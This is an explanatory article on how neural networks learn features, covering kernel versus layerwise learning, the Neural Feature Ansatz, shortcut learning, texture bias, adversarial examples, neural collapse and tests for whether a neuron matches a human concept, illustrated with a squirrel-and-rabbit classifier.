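A fixed kernel can need far more data than a method that learns features layer by layer. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) analyses an artificial task with d random numbers as input. A small set of hidden variables each depend on products of two inputs. A further hidden variable, which determines the label, depends on products of two of those, so the label depends on products of four inputs. With 100 inputs, there are about 3.9 million ways to choose four, and a fixed kernel does not favour the ones that matter. It needs on the order of d⁴ examples, or 100 million, before it does better than guessing.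 A method that learns the hidden variables one layer at a time needs on the order of d^(2+ε), where d^ε is the number of hidden variables in the first set. If that set has ten variables, this is 100,000 examples. These figures leave out constant factors, so only the gap between them is informative.

The task was designed to have hidden layers of structure. The advantage is much smaller on some ordinary data, as the comparison on tabular datasets below shows.

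### The Neural Feature Ansatz

Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and others proposed a formula for what a layer learns outside the lazy regime. It appeared in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), a preprint of a paper they published in 2024, and is now known as the Neural Feature Ansatz. (An ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer.) According to the formula, a trained layer gives large weights to the directions in its input that most affect the network's output.

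Two tables of numbers make this precise. If W is the table of a layer's weights, then WᵀW shows which directions in the layer's input the weights amplify. Its entry for input i paired with itself is the sum of the squared weights on that input, taken over all the neurons in the layer. The other table is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. For each training example, ∇f lists how much the output would change if each of the layer's inputs rose slightly. Multiplying every entry of this list by every other entry gives a table, (∇f)(∇f)ᵀ, and the AGOP is the average of these tables over all n examples:

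AGOP = (1/n) Σᵢ (∇fᵢ)(∇fᵢ)ᵀ

The ansatz is that WᵀW is proportional to the AGOP raised to some power.

Suppose a layer receives a tail input and a grass input. On every picture, a small increase in the tail input changes the output by 0.9 times that increase, and a small increase in the grass input changes it by 0.1 times that increase. The gradient is (0.9, 0.1), and the table has 0.81 for tail with tail, 0.01 for grass with grass, and 0.09 for the mixed entries. The ansatz predicts that the sum of the squared weights on the tail input is 81 times the sum for the grass input.

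The evidence for the ansatz is a correlation that researchers have measured in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers, the design behind most language models. The preprint reports a closer match in networks where feature learning should occur, such as those with starting weights near zero.

The formula also led to the Recursive Feature Machine, a new learning method that doesn't use backpropagation. It fits a kernel method to the data, calculates the AGOP of the result, uses it to give more weight to the input directions that most affected the predictions, and repeats. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy (2024) proved in *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* that a linear version can fill in missing entries of a table that has a simple underlying structure. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive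 Feature Machines* (2026) lists monitoring and steering AI models among the method's recent applications. These results show that the AGOP is useful for finding features, but they don't establish that gradient descent in a deep network finds them for the same reason.

### A formula with a proof

*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) derives an alternative to the ansatz from the training rule. The version presented at the ICLR conference, *FACT* (2026), describes the ansatz as "an educated guess" that lacks a theoretical basis.

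The proof takes a few lines. Weight decay pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size, and the training examples push back. When training has converged, the two forces must cancel, because otherwise the weights would still be changing. If λ is the strength of the weight decay, hᵢ is the layer's input on example i, and gᵢ is the gradient of the error with respect to the layer's output, this means

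λW + (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢhᵢᵀ = 0

Multiplying by Wᵀ turns gᵢ into the gradient of the error with respect to the layer's input, ∇ℓᵢ. Rearranging gives the theorem:

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ (∇ℓᵢ)hᵢᵀ

Weight decay gradually erases a feature, such as a tail detector, once it no longer helps to reduce the error on any picture.

The two formulas usually give similar answers, and Boix-Adsera and his co-authors show algebraically why for a common family of kernels. They also built a case where the formulas give very different answers. The correct output is 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and the input is almost always (1, 1, 0, 0). On that input only x₁ and x₂ affect the output, so they dominate the AGOP, which is an average over examples. But the network must also handle the rare other inputs correctly, which requires much larger weights on x₃ and x₄ because their product has a coefficient 50 times as large. After training,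 the new formula matched the layer's weights with a cosine similarity of 0.994, where 1 would be perfect agreement, while the AGOP's similarity was below 0.068. The paper also proves that changing the data can bring the AGOP's similarity as close to zero as desired. In an image classifier, the AGOP might likewise understate a feature that matters a great deal on a few unusual pictures.

For more realistic data, the evidence also comes from measurement. In fully connected ReLU networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the new formula generally matched the trained weights better than the ansatz did.

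The two formulas perform about equally well in a Recursive Feature Machine. Over 120 tabular datasets, average accuracy was 85.1% with the AGOP and 85.2% with the new formula. Kernel regression with no feature learning reached 83.7%, less than two percentage points lower. Both versions also solved a harder artificial problem, in which the label depends on the sign of the product of up to four inputs out of 50, and picked out the relevant inputs.

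The theorem applies to any layer that multiplies its input by a table of weights, so unlike the deep linear theory it covers real image classifiers, provided they train with weight decay until they converge. But it explains less than that theory. It holds only at the end of training, and for most of the training run on CIFAR-10 the two sides of the equation hardly correlated, so it can't predict the order in which features form. It also doesn't determine which features a network ends up with, since many different sets of weights can satisfy it, including all zeros.

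### How many examples a feature needs

A network trained on too few examples may never learn a feature, however useful it would be. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) calculates the threshold for a class of two-layer networks. In the paper's setting, each input is d independent random numbers, and the label depends on only a few directions in the input space. The threshold is a ratio of the number of training examples to d.

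They divide the relevant directions into easy and hard ones. An easy direction has some average relationship with the label, and earlier research showed that gradient descent starts to pick it up within a few steps, whatever the ratio. For a hard direction, that relationship averages to zero. For instance, a squirrel's tail may be lighter or darker than its background. Suppose a direction measures this contrast, and its values are +1 and −1 on two squirrels and +0.2 and −0.2 on two rabbits. If we count squirrels as +1 and rabbits as −1, the average of label times contrast is (1 − 1 − 0.2 + 0.2)/4 = 0, so the first correction doesn't pick up the direction. But the average of label times the square of the contrast is (1 + 1 − 0.04 − 0.04)/4 = 0.48, so the direction does help distinguish squirrels from rabbits.

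Montanari and Wang prove that the weights stay almost perpendicular to hard directions for any fixed number of training steps. Any later progress has to come from the curvature of the error. The network is like a ball balanced on a ridge, where the ground is level but falls away on both sides, so a tiny displacement grows. With too few examples, random variation in the data hides this curvature. Above a certain ratio of examples to inputs, the error curves downward in a direction that lines up with the hidden feature.

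A single neuron trained by gradient descent is predicted to need about 6.0 training examples per input dimension to learn a label equal to the square of the input's component along one hidden direction. Simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions agreed well with this prediction. The best known algorithm for the problem needs only 0.5 examples per dimension. With 1,000 input dimensions, the neuron therefore needs about 6,000 examples, while the algorithm needs about 500. So gradient descent can fail to find a feature even when the training data contain enough information to find it.

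Above the threshold, the feature may still form late. In one run with 17.5 examples per dimension, the error on the training data fell while the error on new data stayed near its starting value. The neuron aligned with the hidden direction only later, and the gap between the two errors then closed. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. The delay is longer when the number of examples per dimension is closer to the threshold.

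The threshold in the curvature has been proved to exist. The simulations support the hypothesis that it also governs the later course of training, but this has not been proved. The network studied is very different from an image classifier, because its inputs are pure noise with no edges or textures and only the first of its two layers is trained. The figure of "6 examples per dimension" therefore can't be assumed to apply to photographs.

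### How one layer prepares the next

A tail detector relies on fur and curve detectors in earlier layers, so a theory of which features form also has to cover networks with several layers. Dandi and colleagues propose a simplified version of training, Neural Low-Degree Filtering, in which an explicit calculation determines which features each layer learns.

The procedure starts with the input to a layer, z, and the labels, y, adjusted so that they average zero. It calculates the average of y·z, which gives the direction with the strongest simple correlation with the label. It then calculates the table

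C = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ

For any direction, this table gives the average of the label times the squared value, which was 0.48 in the contrast example. The procedure keeps the few directions whose average is furthest from zero. It passes their values through random weights and a nonlinear function to produce the next layer's input, then repeats the calculation there. It uses ordinary fitting only for the final weights, which turn the last layer into a prediction.

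The paper proves that the selected features are those with the highest correlation of this kind among all features of a fixed complexity. Complexity depends on what the previous layer computes, so a property that is complicated in terms of pixels can be simple in terms of fur and curves. In the task with products of four inputs, the first layer finds the products of two inputs, and the second layer only has to combine pairs of those products. This reduces the number of examples needed from the order of d⁴ to d^(2+ε).

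Depth helps only if each intermediate feature is detectably related to the label by itself. If fur and curves predicted "squirrel" only after a later layer combined them, the early layers in this model would not select either one, and the tail detector would never form.

Each feature also needs enough examples for its true correlation with the label to exceed the largest correlation that chance would produce among all the candidate features. Chance correlations shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so a feature with half the correlation needs about four times as many examples, other things equal. Networks should therefore learn features for common animals and obvious parts from smaller datasets than they need for rarer animals or subtler parts.

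Dandi and his co-authors argue that Recursive Feature Machines are at a disadvantage on layered tasks like the ones they study. These machines first fit a predictor and then compute its gradients, which contain little information about the right features until the predictor is better than guessing. Their analysis suggests that such machines need about as much data as a fixed kernel, though they don't fully prove this for the deep version.

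The link to ordinary training is partly proved. Each neuron's early corrections approximately follow the two averages in the procedure if the program trains one layer at a time and the starting weights are tiny, with each layer's weights much smaller than the previous layer's. The paper hypothesizes that this describes deep networks more generally.

The researchers tested it on CIFAR-10 photographs, with the categories merged into animals and vehicles. With little data and few training steps, the procedure made fewer errors than networks trained one layer at a time by gradient descent. Individual features also appeared at close to the predicted numbers of examples. Of these theories of feature order, this one comes closest to a real image classifier, but telling animals from vehicles is the kind of broad distinction that should be easiest to learn. The procedure also finishes each layer before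 starting the next, whereas backpropagation can still adjust a fur detector after a tail detector has begun to use it.

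## Why might the network learn something other than the tail?

Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the error, so any clue that predicts the labels can become a feature, even if it has nothing to do with the animal. In the earlier example, grass appeared with both animals, so the corrections to its weight roughly cancelled. Suppose instead that every squirrel in the training set is on grass and every rabbit is on a bare floor, with the same starting weights and learning rate as before.

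| | Bushy tail | Long ear | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| After a squirrel on grass | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| After a rabbit on a bare floor | 0.29 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| After a second squirrel on grass | 0.40 | −0.04 | 0.30 |

Tail and grass are always present or absent together, so their weights get identical corrections. The tail weight keeps the 0.10 lead it happened to have before training. If the two starting weights were swapped, grass would lead by the same amount.

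If we now give the network a rabbit on grass, the neuron's total is −0.04 + 0.30 = 0.26, and the network assigns squirrel a probability of 0.55. Grass has become a shortcut, a clue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when circumstances change. Testing the network on new photographs from the same source would not reveal the problem, because their squirrels would be on grass too. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

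### Sheep and woks

Real classifiers make mistakes of this kind. In Nautilus' *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018), Janelle Shane, a research scientist in optics, describes giving Microsoft's Azure image service photographs of green, treeless landscapes without animals. The service tagged every one she tried with "sheep". Classifiers also failed to recognise sheep in unusual settings or colours, labelling sheep indoors as cats, sheep on leashes as dogs and orange-painted sheep as flowers. Shane suggests that the software responds to a combination of fur-like texture and green surroundings. This fits both kinds of mistake, but it is a guess based on the outputs, and she gives examples without error rates.

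The evidence is better when researchers find a suspected shortcut inside the network and then test it by changing pictures. OpenAI and researchers at Google did this with activation atlases, which use hundreds of thousands of example activations to map what a network's neurons jointly represent. One atlas showed how a classifier told woks from frying pans. Some of the differences were sensible, such as woks being rounder and deeper, but noodles also counted as evidence for a wok. When the researchers added noodles to a corner of frying pan pictures, the classifier mislabelled them as woks 45% of the time.

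Noodles often come with woks, so this feature would help on most ordinary photographs. The labels did not indicate that only the pan mattered, so learning the feature was not an error in training.

### Texture or shape?

A shortcut can also be part of the animal. A squirrel's tail has long, loose fur and a long upward curve, and either the texture or the shape could be enough to predict the label.

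Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks classify pictures by shape or by texture. They used software that redraws one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, then chose one of 16 categories. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same pictures.

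Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's, 17.2% of VGG16's and 31.2% of InceptionV1's.

Geirhos and his co-authors tested whether the training pictures were responsible by making a version of ImageNet in which each photograph took on the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicted the label, but the shapes mostly survived. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time in the conflict test. A ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs has the same design, so its preference for texture must have come from the training data.

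They also tested a modified ResNet-50 that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how the patches were arranged. On ordinary ImageNet, its top five guesses included the right answer 70.0% of the time, against 92.9% for the full network. On the painted version, the modified network's score fell to 10.0%. So a network can usually get the ImageNet label within five guesses from fragments far too small to show a tail.

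For several years, many researchers took these results to mean that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this. They make three criticisms of the conflict pictures and the way people responded to them:

- The "texture" taken from an object often included its colours and pieces of its outline.
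- The texture covered the background as well as the object, so there was more of it for the network to pick up.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

They also argue that a forced choice shows which clue a network follows when clues conflict, which may not be the clue it depends on in ordinary pictures. In their own experiment, they removed one kind of clue at a time, using 800 pictures in 16 categories and 20 human participants. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also disrupted local shape (the shape of parts). A smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges reduced texture, and converting to greyscale removed colour. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

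| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost the most accuracy when images lost their local shape. Modern training methods more than doubled the accuracy it kept in that condition, so this weakness isn't inherent in the network's design either.

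However, the comparison between shape and texture is less even than it looks in the table. By the paper's measures, a similar smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left only about 18% of the shape. Shuffling was the stronger treatment, so we would expect it to reduce accuracy more. Burgert and his co-authors acknowledge that their filters reduce clues without eliminating them, and that shuffling adds artificial block edges.

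In both studies, overall outline matters fairly little to a ResNet-50 with basic training. If such a network has a squirrel-tail detector, it probably depends more on short stretches of furry edge than on the curve of the whole tail. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same design on other kinds of pictures, it relied more on colour for medical images and more on texture for aerial and satellite images.

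### Patterns that people cannot see

Some predictive clues are too faint for people to notice. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, pictures altered so slightly that they look the same to a person but a network misclassifies them. Ilyas and colleagues propose that these alterations often work by changing features that do help predict labels.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" calls a feature useful if the average of label times feature is positive, and robust if that average stays positive even when someone makes the most damaging small change to every picture. Suppose a tail feature has an average of 0.8, and a small change to the pixels can lower it by 0.1. The average is still 0.7, so the feature is robust. If a faint pattern has an average of 0.3 and the same change can lower it by 0.5, the average falls to −0.2, so the pattern is useful on ordinary pictures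 but not robust. Ordinary training does not distinguish between these two kinds of feature and will use both.

To test whether the faint patterns predict labels, Ilyas and his co-authors built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They took a CIFAR-10 photograph of, say, a dog, altered it very slightly so that an existing network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". After doing this for the whole training set, they trained a new network on the altered pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

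When the false categories were chosen at random, the new network was right 63.3% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. In a second version, each category always got the same false label, so all the dogs might be labelled as cats. A network that relied on visible features would learn to call dogs cats and do badly in the test, but the new network still scored 43.7%. A network trained on the original photographs scored 95.3%.

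*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), in the journal Distill, collects six comments on the paper. Two commenters repeated the experiment with false labels, and both got it to work despite initial scepticism.

The comments narrowed the claim. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations might also contain weak traces of visible features. A simple classifier that used only robust features reached 23.5% when trained on the set with random false labels, so these traces may explain part of the 63.3%. On the set with fixed false labels it reached only 6.81%, which is below chance, so the 43.7% is stronger evidence than the 63.3%.

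In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that some adversarial examples do not come from useful features. He designed alterations that fooled one network but not others trained for the same task. When he repeated the false-label experiment with these alterations, the new network got 2.8% of ordinary photographs right, compared with 33.2% for standard alterations in his setup. Ilyas and his co-authors replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features.

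Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that faint, non-robust patterns are shortcuts specific to one kind of training, rather than generally useful features. They extracted these patterns from networks trained on labels and tested whether other kinds of training could use them. On a small version of ImageNet, a network trained with labels on these patterns alone kept 64.5% of the accuracy it had with ordinary pictures. A diffusion model, which learns without labels by removing noise from pictures, kept only 14.1%. With robust features, the figures were 88.0% and 86.1%. Some advantage for label training was likely, because the patterns came from label-trained networks. Still, the result suggests that labels encourage networks to learn patterns they would mostly not learn under other training objectives.

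Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer another explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. If the tail direction overlaps slightly with those of hundreds of other features, someone could alter a picture to activate each of those features a little, and the small effects would add up to a false "tail" signal. The alteration would look like noise because the other features have nothing to do with tails. On this view, a network can learn from falsely labelled pictures because the alterations contain mixtures of ordinary useful features.

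Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition makes networks easier to fool, using small artificial networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 neurons. More superposition generally did make these networks easier to fool, and training them to resist altered inputs reduced superposition. In an 18-layer ResNet, they could measure superposition only indirectly and could not control it. They therefore claim only that it is one cause of adversarial examples, though they suspect it may be the main one.

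The patterns may also be more visible to people than the experiments suggest. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a study in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images. They did well above chance on most of the images.

If Ilyas and his co-authors are right, an explanation of a "squirrel" decision that mentioned only tails and ears would be easy to understand, but it would leave out these patterns, which also helped determine the score.

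### How one clue can crowd out another

When one clue is enough to label the pictures, it often keeps a network from learning the others, even though the network could in principle learn the grass, the fur and the tail's curve together. The network tends to learn the simplest clue, which is known as simplicity bias.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) demonstrates an extreme form of this bias with artificial data. In one dataset, a single number in the input separates the two categories with one straight cut. Several other numbers also predict the category, but only through a complicated rule with five pieces. After training, the researchers scrambled one kind of clue at a time and measured how well the network still ranked the two categories, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Scrambling the simple clue reduced the score to 0.5, but scrambling all the complicated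 clues left it at 1.0, so the network did not depend on them. Adding more of the complicated clues did not change this.

The bias toward simple clues is harder to show in photographs, because their clues don't come ranked by simplicity. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because there was no rigorous general definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can do harm when some groups of pictures are more complex for the model than others, even if the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut.

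Gradient starvation is one explanation for why the other clues go unlearned. When the squirrel-and-rabbit network was close to guessing, a squirrel picture produced an error signal of −0.47 at the squirrel score. Suppose a grass detector forms first, because grass is a simpler pattern than a tail, and soon raises the picture's squirrel probability to 0.99. The error signal then shrinks to −0.01. Every other neuron depends on the same signal, so a half-formed tail detector now gets corrections 47 times weaker than it would have received at the start.

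*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases in which a feature that appears in every example of a category slows the learning of one that appears in only some of them.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a two-layer network with 500 neurons, trained to separate two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both the horizontal and vertical positions of the points and learned a curved boundary. When the groups were slightly further apart, so that a straight line just fitted between them, the network used only the horizontal position. Training for longer, adding weight decay and changing the network's design did not bring the curve back.

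The paper also proves that when two features tend to affect the same examples, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. This differs from the linear networks of Saxe and his co-authors, in which a strong mode doesn't hold back a weak one, and the weak one is just learned later. But the proof assumes the lazy regime, where features hardly change during training, so it only covers how much a network uses each existing feature. The evidence that starvation also stops new features from forming comes from experiments.

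The proposed remedy is to replace weight decay with a penalty on large scores. In the example with points, this restrained the dominant feature and restored the curved boundary. The penalty isn't always desirable, though. If grass predicts squirrels in every photograph the network will ever process, ignoring weaker clues may keep it from learning coincidental patterns in the training set.

### Learning one of several parts

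One clue can crowd out another even when both are equally simple and belong to the object. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) studies "multi-view data", in which any one of several parts is enough to identify a category. For example, a car can be recognised by its wheels, headlights or windows.

In the squirrel version of their thought experiment, 80% of squirrel photographs show both the tail and the face, 10% show only the tail and 10% show only the face. Rabbit photographs show that animal's two identifying parts in the same proportions. Early in training, the network learns one part for each animal, say the tail for squirrels. It then classifies 90% of the squirrel pictures correctly, and those pictures no longer produce much of an error signal. The remaining 10%, which show only the face, are too few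 for the network to learn a new feature from, so it memorises them individually, using accidental details. It ends up with 100% accuracy on the training pictures and 90% on new ones.

The network is equally likely to learn either part, and its random starting weights determine which one it learns. If the same network were trained ten times on the same photographs, with new starting weights each time, about five of the runs might produce a tail detector. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a general version of this for a two-layer convolutional network.

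If this account is right, averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks should help, because together they will have learned all the parts. Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten copies of a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The copies averaged 71.7% accuracy on new pictures, with very little variation between them. Combining their outputs raised accuracy to 76.9%. Training all ten together as one large network gave only 68.9%, so the gain did not come from size. Maps of the regions that mattered to each copy in a car photograph also differed.

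They also tested whether trained networks contain redundant clues. They discarded seven eighths of the neurons in a middle layer and trained new networks on the activations of the rest. For one large network, accuracy fell only from 81.2% to 80.1%. This fits the idea that many different parts are sufficient, although it doesn't identify them.

A single network can learn the missing parts if it gets more informative labels. In distillation, the program trains a new network to reproduce the combined output of the ten, such as "90% cat, 10% car", instead of the plain label "cat". A cat's eyes may slightly resemble a car's headlights, so the combined output includes a small car score. To reproduce that score, the new network must learn to detect headlights, even if it can already recognise every car by its wheels. For the ResNet above, distillation raised a single network's accuracy from 71.7%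 to 73.7%.

### Coarse and fine labels

The choice of categories also affects how strongly training pushes the network to detect tails. Suppose a training set has 100 squirrels and 100 rabbits, and only the squirrels have bushy tails. If squirrels are labelled +1 and rabbits −1, and a bushy tail counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the average of label times tail is 100/200 = 0.5. Now suppose the categories are mammals (+1) and birds (−1), with 100 pictures of each, and only five of the mammals are squirrels. If no other animal in the set has a bushy tail, the average is 5/200 = 0.025, so the first corrections towards a tail detector are 20 times weaker. Feathers, which appear on all the birds and none of the mammals, have an average of −0.5. The network could soon use feathers to classify nearly every picture correctly, which would leave little error to drive further corrections towards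 a tail detector.

Finer labels help only if they separate animals with different tails. If the two categories are "fox squirrel" and "grey squirrel", every picture has a bushy tail and the average is (100 − 100)/200 = 0, so coat colour would be much more useful. A long list such as ImageNet's 1,000 categories pushes the network to learn both kinds of feature, because it has to tell a fox squirrel from similar animals as well as from dogs and lorries.

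Captions can describe more than a category name does. In the experiment by Burgert and his co-authors, the network most similar to people was a version of CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text. When local shape was disrupted, it kept 76% of its accuracy, the same as people, while ViT, a network of the same size, kept 64%. However, DeiT, also the same size, kept 73% without training on paired text, so the training recipe may explain much of the difference.

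### Neural collapse

Labels also affect how much detail remains in the last layer before the scores. Developers often continue training after the network classifies every training picture correctly, since the error can still get smaller. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), Papyan, Han and Donoho reported that during this extra training, the last layer's activations for all training pictures in a category move towards that category's average, until the differences between them become negligible. The averages spread out until each is equally far from all the others. With three categories, they form an equilateral triangle.

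In a fully collapsed network, a picture of a squirrel with its tail in view and one of a squirrel with its tail behind a tree would produce the same last-layer activations, so nobody could tell from that layer whether the tail was visible. If the label were just "mammal", squirrels and rabbits would be indistinguishable there too. Equal spacing between classes also removes information about how similar they are, because "squirrel" would be no closer to "rabbit" than to "fire engine".

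Real networks only approach full neural collapse. According to *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), collapse begins before the network classifies all the training pictures correctly and progresses gradually. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 did not show the same collapse on new pictures, so it kept some detail within categories for those pictures.

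Researchers disagree about whether collapse helps. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes it as often beneficial and says it can improve performance on new data. The 2022 paper found several settings where more collapse on the training pictures went with worse results on new pictures or new tasks. The worse results on new tasks would make sense if those tasks need details that didn't matter for the original labels.

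Neural collapse is defined only for the last layer, and earlier layers may keep much more detail. A tail detector must be active when a squirrel's tail is visible and inactive when it is hidden, so the layer that contains the detector cannot have collapsed completely. A tail detector should therefore be more likely to appear in the middle layers than in the last.

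## When does a learned feature match a human concept?

Suppose we search the middle layers of a network trained to tell squirrels from rabbits and find a neuron that is active on many of the squirrel pictures. We should run four tests before we call it a bushy-tail detector.

- Precision: when the neuron is active, the picture nearly always shows a bushy tail.
- Recall: when a picture shows a bushy tail, the neuron is nearly always active.
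- Use: later layers rely on the neuron's activation to compute the scores.
- Unusual cases: the neuron still responds correctly to pictures unlike those in training. It should be active on a fox's tail, but inactive on a feather duster or a squirrel with a shaved tail.

A neuron can pass some of these tests and fail others. The table gives four invented examples. In the ordinary test pictures for these examples, nearly every squirrel has its tail in view, no other animal has a bushy tail, and some of the rabbits are fluffy.

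| What activates the neuron | Precision | Recall | Use | Unusual cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey squirrels' tails only | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail: inactive on the fox |
| Any fluffy texture | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail: active on the duster |
| Squirrels' faces | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail: active on the shaved squirrel |
| Bushy tails, but all outgoing weights are zero | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

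The face neuron would be the easiest to mislabel, because it looks like a tail detector until someone tests it on a squirrel without a bushy tail.

Narrow and mixed features also occur in real classifiers. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a network to recognise 70 families of aircraft. The study then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. One feature responded mainly to rear landing gear, but the 50 image patches that activated it most were all from Boeing 737s, and some showed the area around the engine. Two other features responded to cabin windows, one on business jets and the other on airliners. The names "landing gear" and "window" would be too broad for these features. The top 50 patches leave out weaker responses, so they give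 only a rough idea of recall.

### Counting the overlap

Precision and recall are easy to calculate once people have marked which pictures show the concept. Suppose a neuron is active on 100 of 1,000 pictures, 90 of the 1,000 show a bushy tail, and 60 are in both groups.

- Precision is 60/100 = 0.60.
- Recall is 60/90 = 0.67.
- Intersection over union, the number of pictures in both groups divided by the number in at least one, is 60/(100 + 90 − 60) = 60/130 = 0.46.

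Another common summary, the F1 score, is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two group sizes, which is 120/190 = 0.63 here.

If a neuron were active on 100 pictures chosen at random, about nine of them would show a bushy tail, for a precision of 0.09. Our neuron is far better than chance, but 40 of the 100 pictures it is active on show no bushy tail, and it is inactive on a third of all pictures that show one. These figures also depend on the activation cutoff above which we count the neuron as active. A higher cutoff would usually improve precision and reduce recall.

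Precision also depends on how common tails are. Suppose only 9 of the 1,000 pictures show a bushy tail, and the neuron responds to tails and to other pictures at the same rates as before. It would be active on 6 of the tails and about 44 other pictures, so its precision would fall to 0.12. A detector that is fairly precise on a set full of squirrels could be wrong most of the times it activates on ordinary holiday photographs.

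How well a neuron seems to match a concept also depends on which other concepts researchers test. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) defines a neuron's saliency for a concept as the strength of the association between its activations and that concept, and its selectivity as that concept's share of its total saliency across a list of concepts. If a neuron's saliency is 0.3 for bushy tails, 0.2 for long fur and 0.1 for trees, its selectivity for tails is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Without long fur on the list, the same neuron's selectivity for tails would be 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Knauer and colleagues found that less than 1% of neurons in TabPFN, a network for data in tables, had both statistically significant saliency and statistically significant selectivity for particular medical diagnoses.

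### Concepts as sets of examples

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) build a general account from these overlaps. They define a concept as a set of examples, and they treat the set of inputs that activate a neuron as a concept too. Whether a neuron has learned "bushy tail" then depends on how closely the set of inputs that activate it matches the set of bushy-tail examples.

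They distinguish three degrees to which a neuron can match a concept. A neuron *detects* a concept if it is active on every example of it, which is a weak requirement, since a neuron that is always active detects every concept. It *separates* the concept if it is also inactive on every other input in the data. It *approximates* the concept if, on inputs from outside the data, it is also active on nearly all examples of the concept and almost nothing else, which is close to the test with unusual cases. Our neuron misses 30 of the 90 tails, so it doesn't meet the requirement for detection.

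The account also covers groups of neurons, where an input counts as a match only if it activates every neuron in the group. Suppose a layer measures fluffiness, and rabbits score 1, squirrels 2 and long-haired cats 3. One ReLU neuron can be active above some value or below some value, so it can't separate the squirrels from both other animals. Two neurons can, if one is active above 1.5 and the other below 2.5. But if some squirrels scored 1, others scored 3 and the rabbits scored 2, no group of such neurons would work, because any range that contains 1 and 3 also contains 2. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this rule for layers with many dimensions. The proof shows which concepts suitable neurons could separate, but not whether training would produce those neurons.

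In an experiment on ten ImageNet categories, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on another network's description of each picture. For the tench, a kind of fish, the best single neuron in one autoencoder had an F1 score of 0.446, while a group of five reached 0.768. So a network may represent a concept fairly well even when no single neuron does.

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that people consider unrelated. On the set-based account, which accepts any set of things as a concept, whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on people's vocabulary. A neuron that is active on tigers and cars has two meanings for us because we have a word for each but none for the combination. Likewise, someone who had words for knives, forks and spoons but not for cutlery might call a cutlery detector polysemantic. But cutlery has a common purpose, whereas "tiger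 or car" may be no more than a list, and the set-based account doesn't explain this difference.

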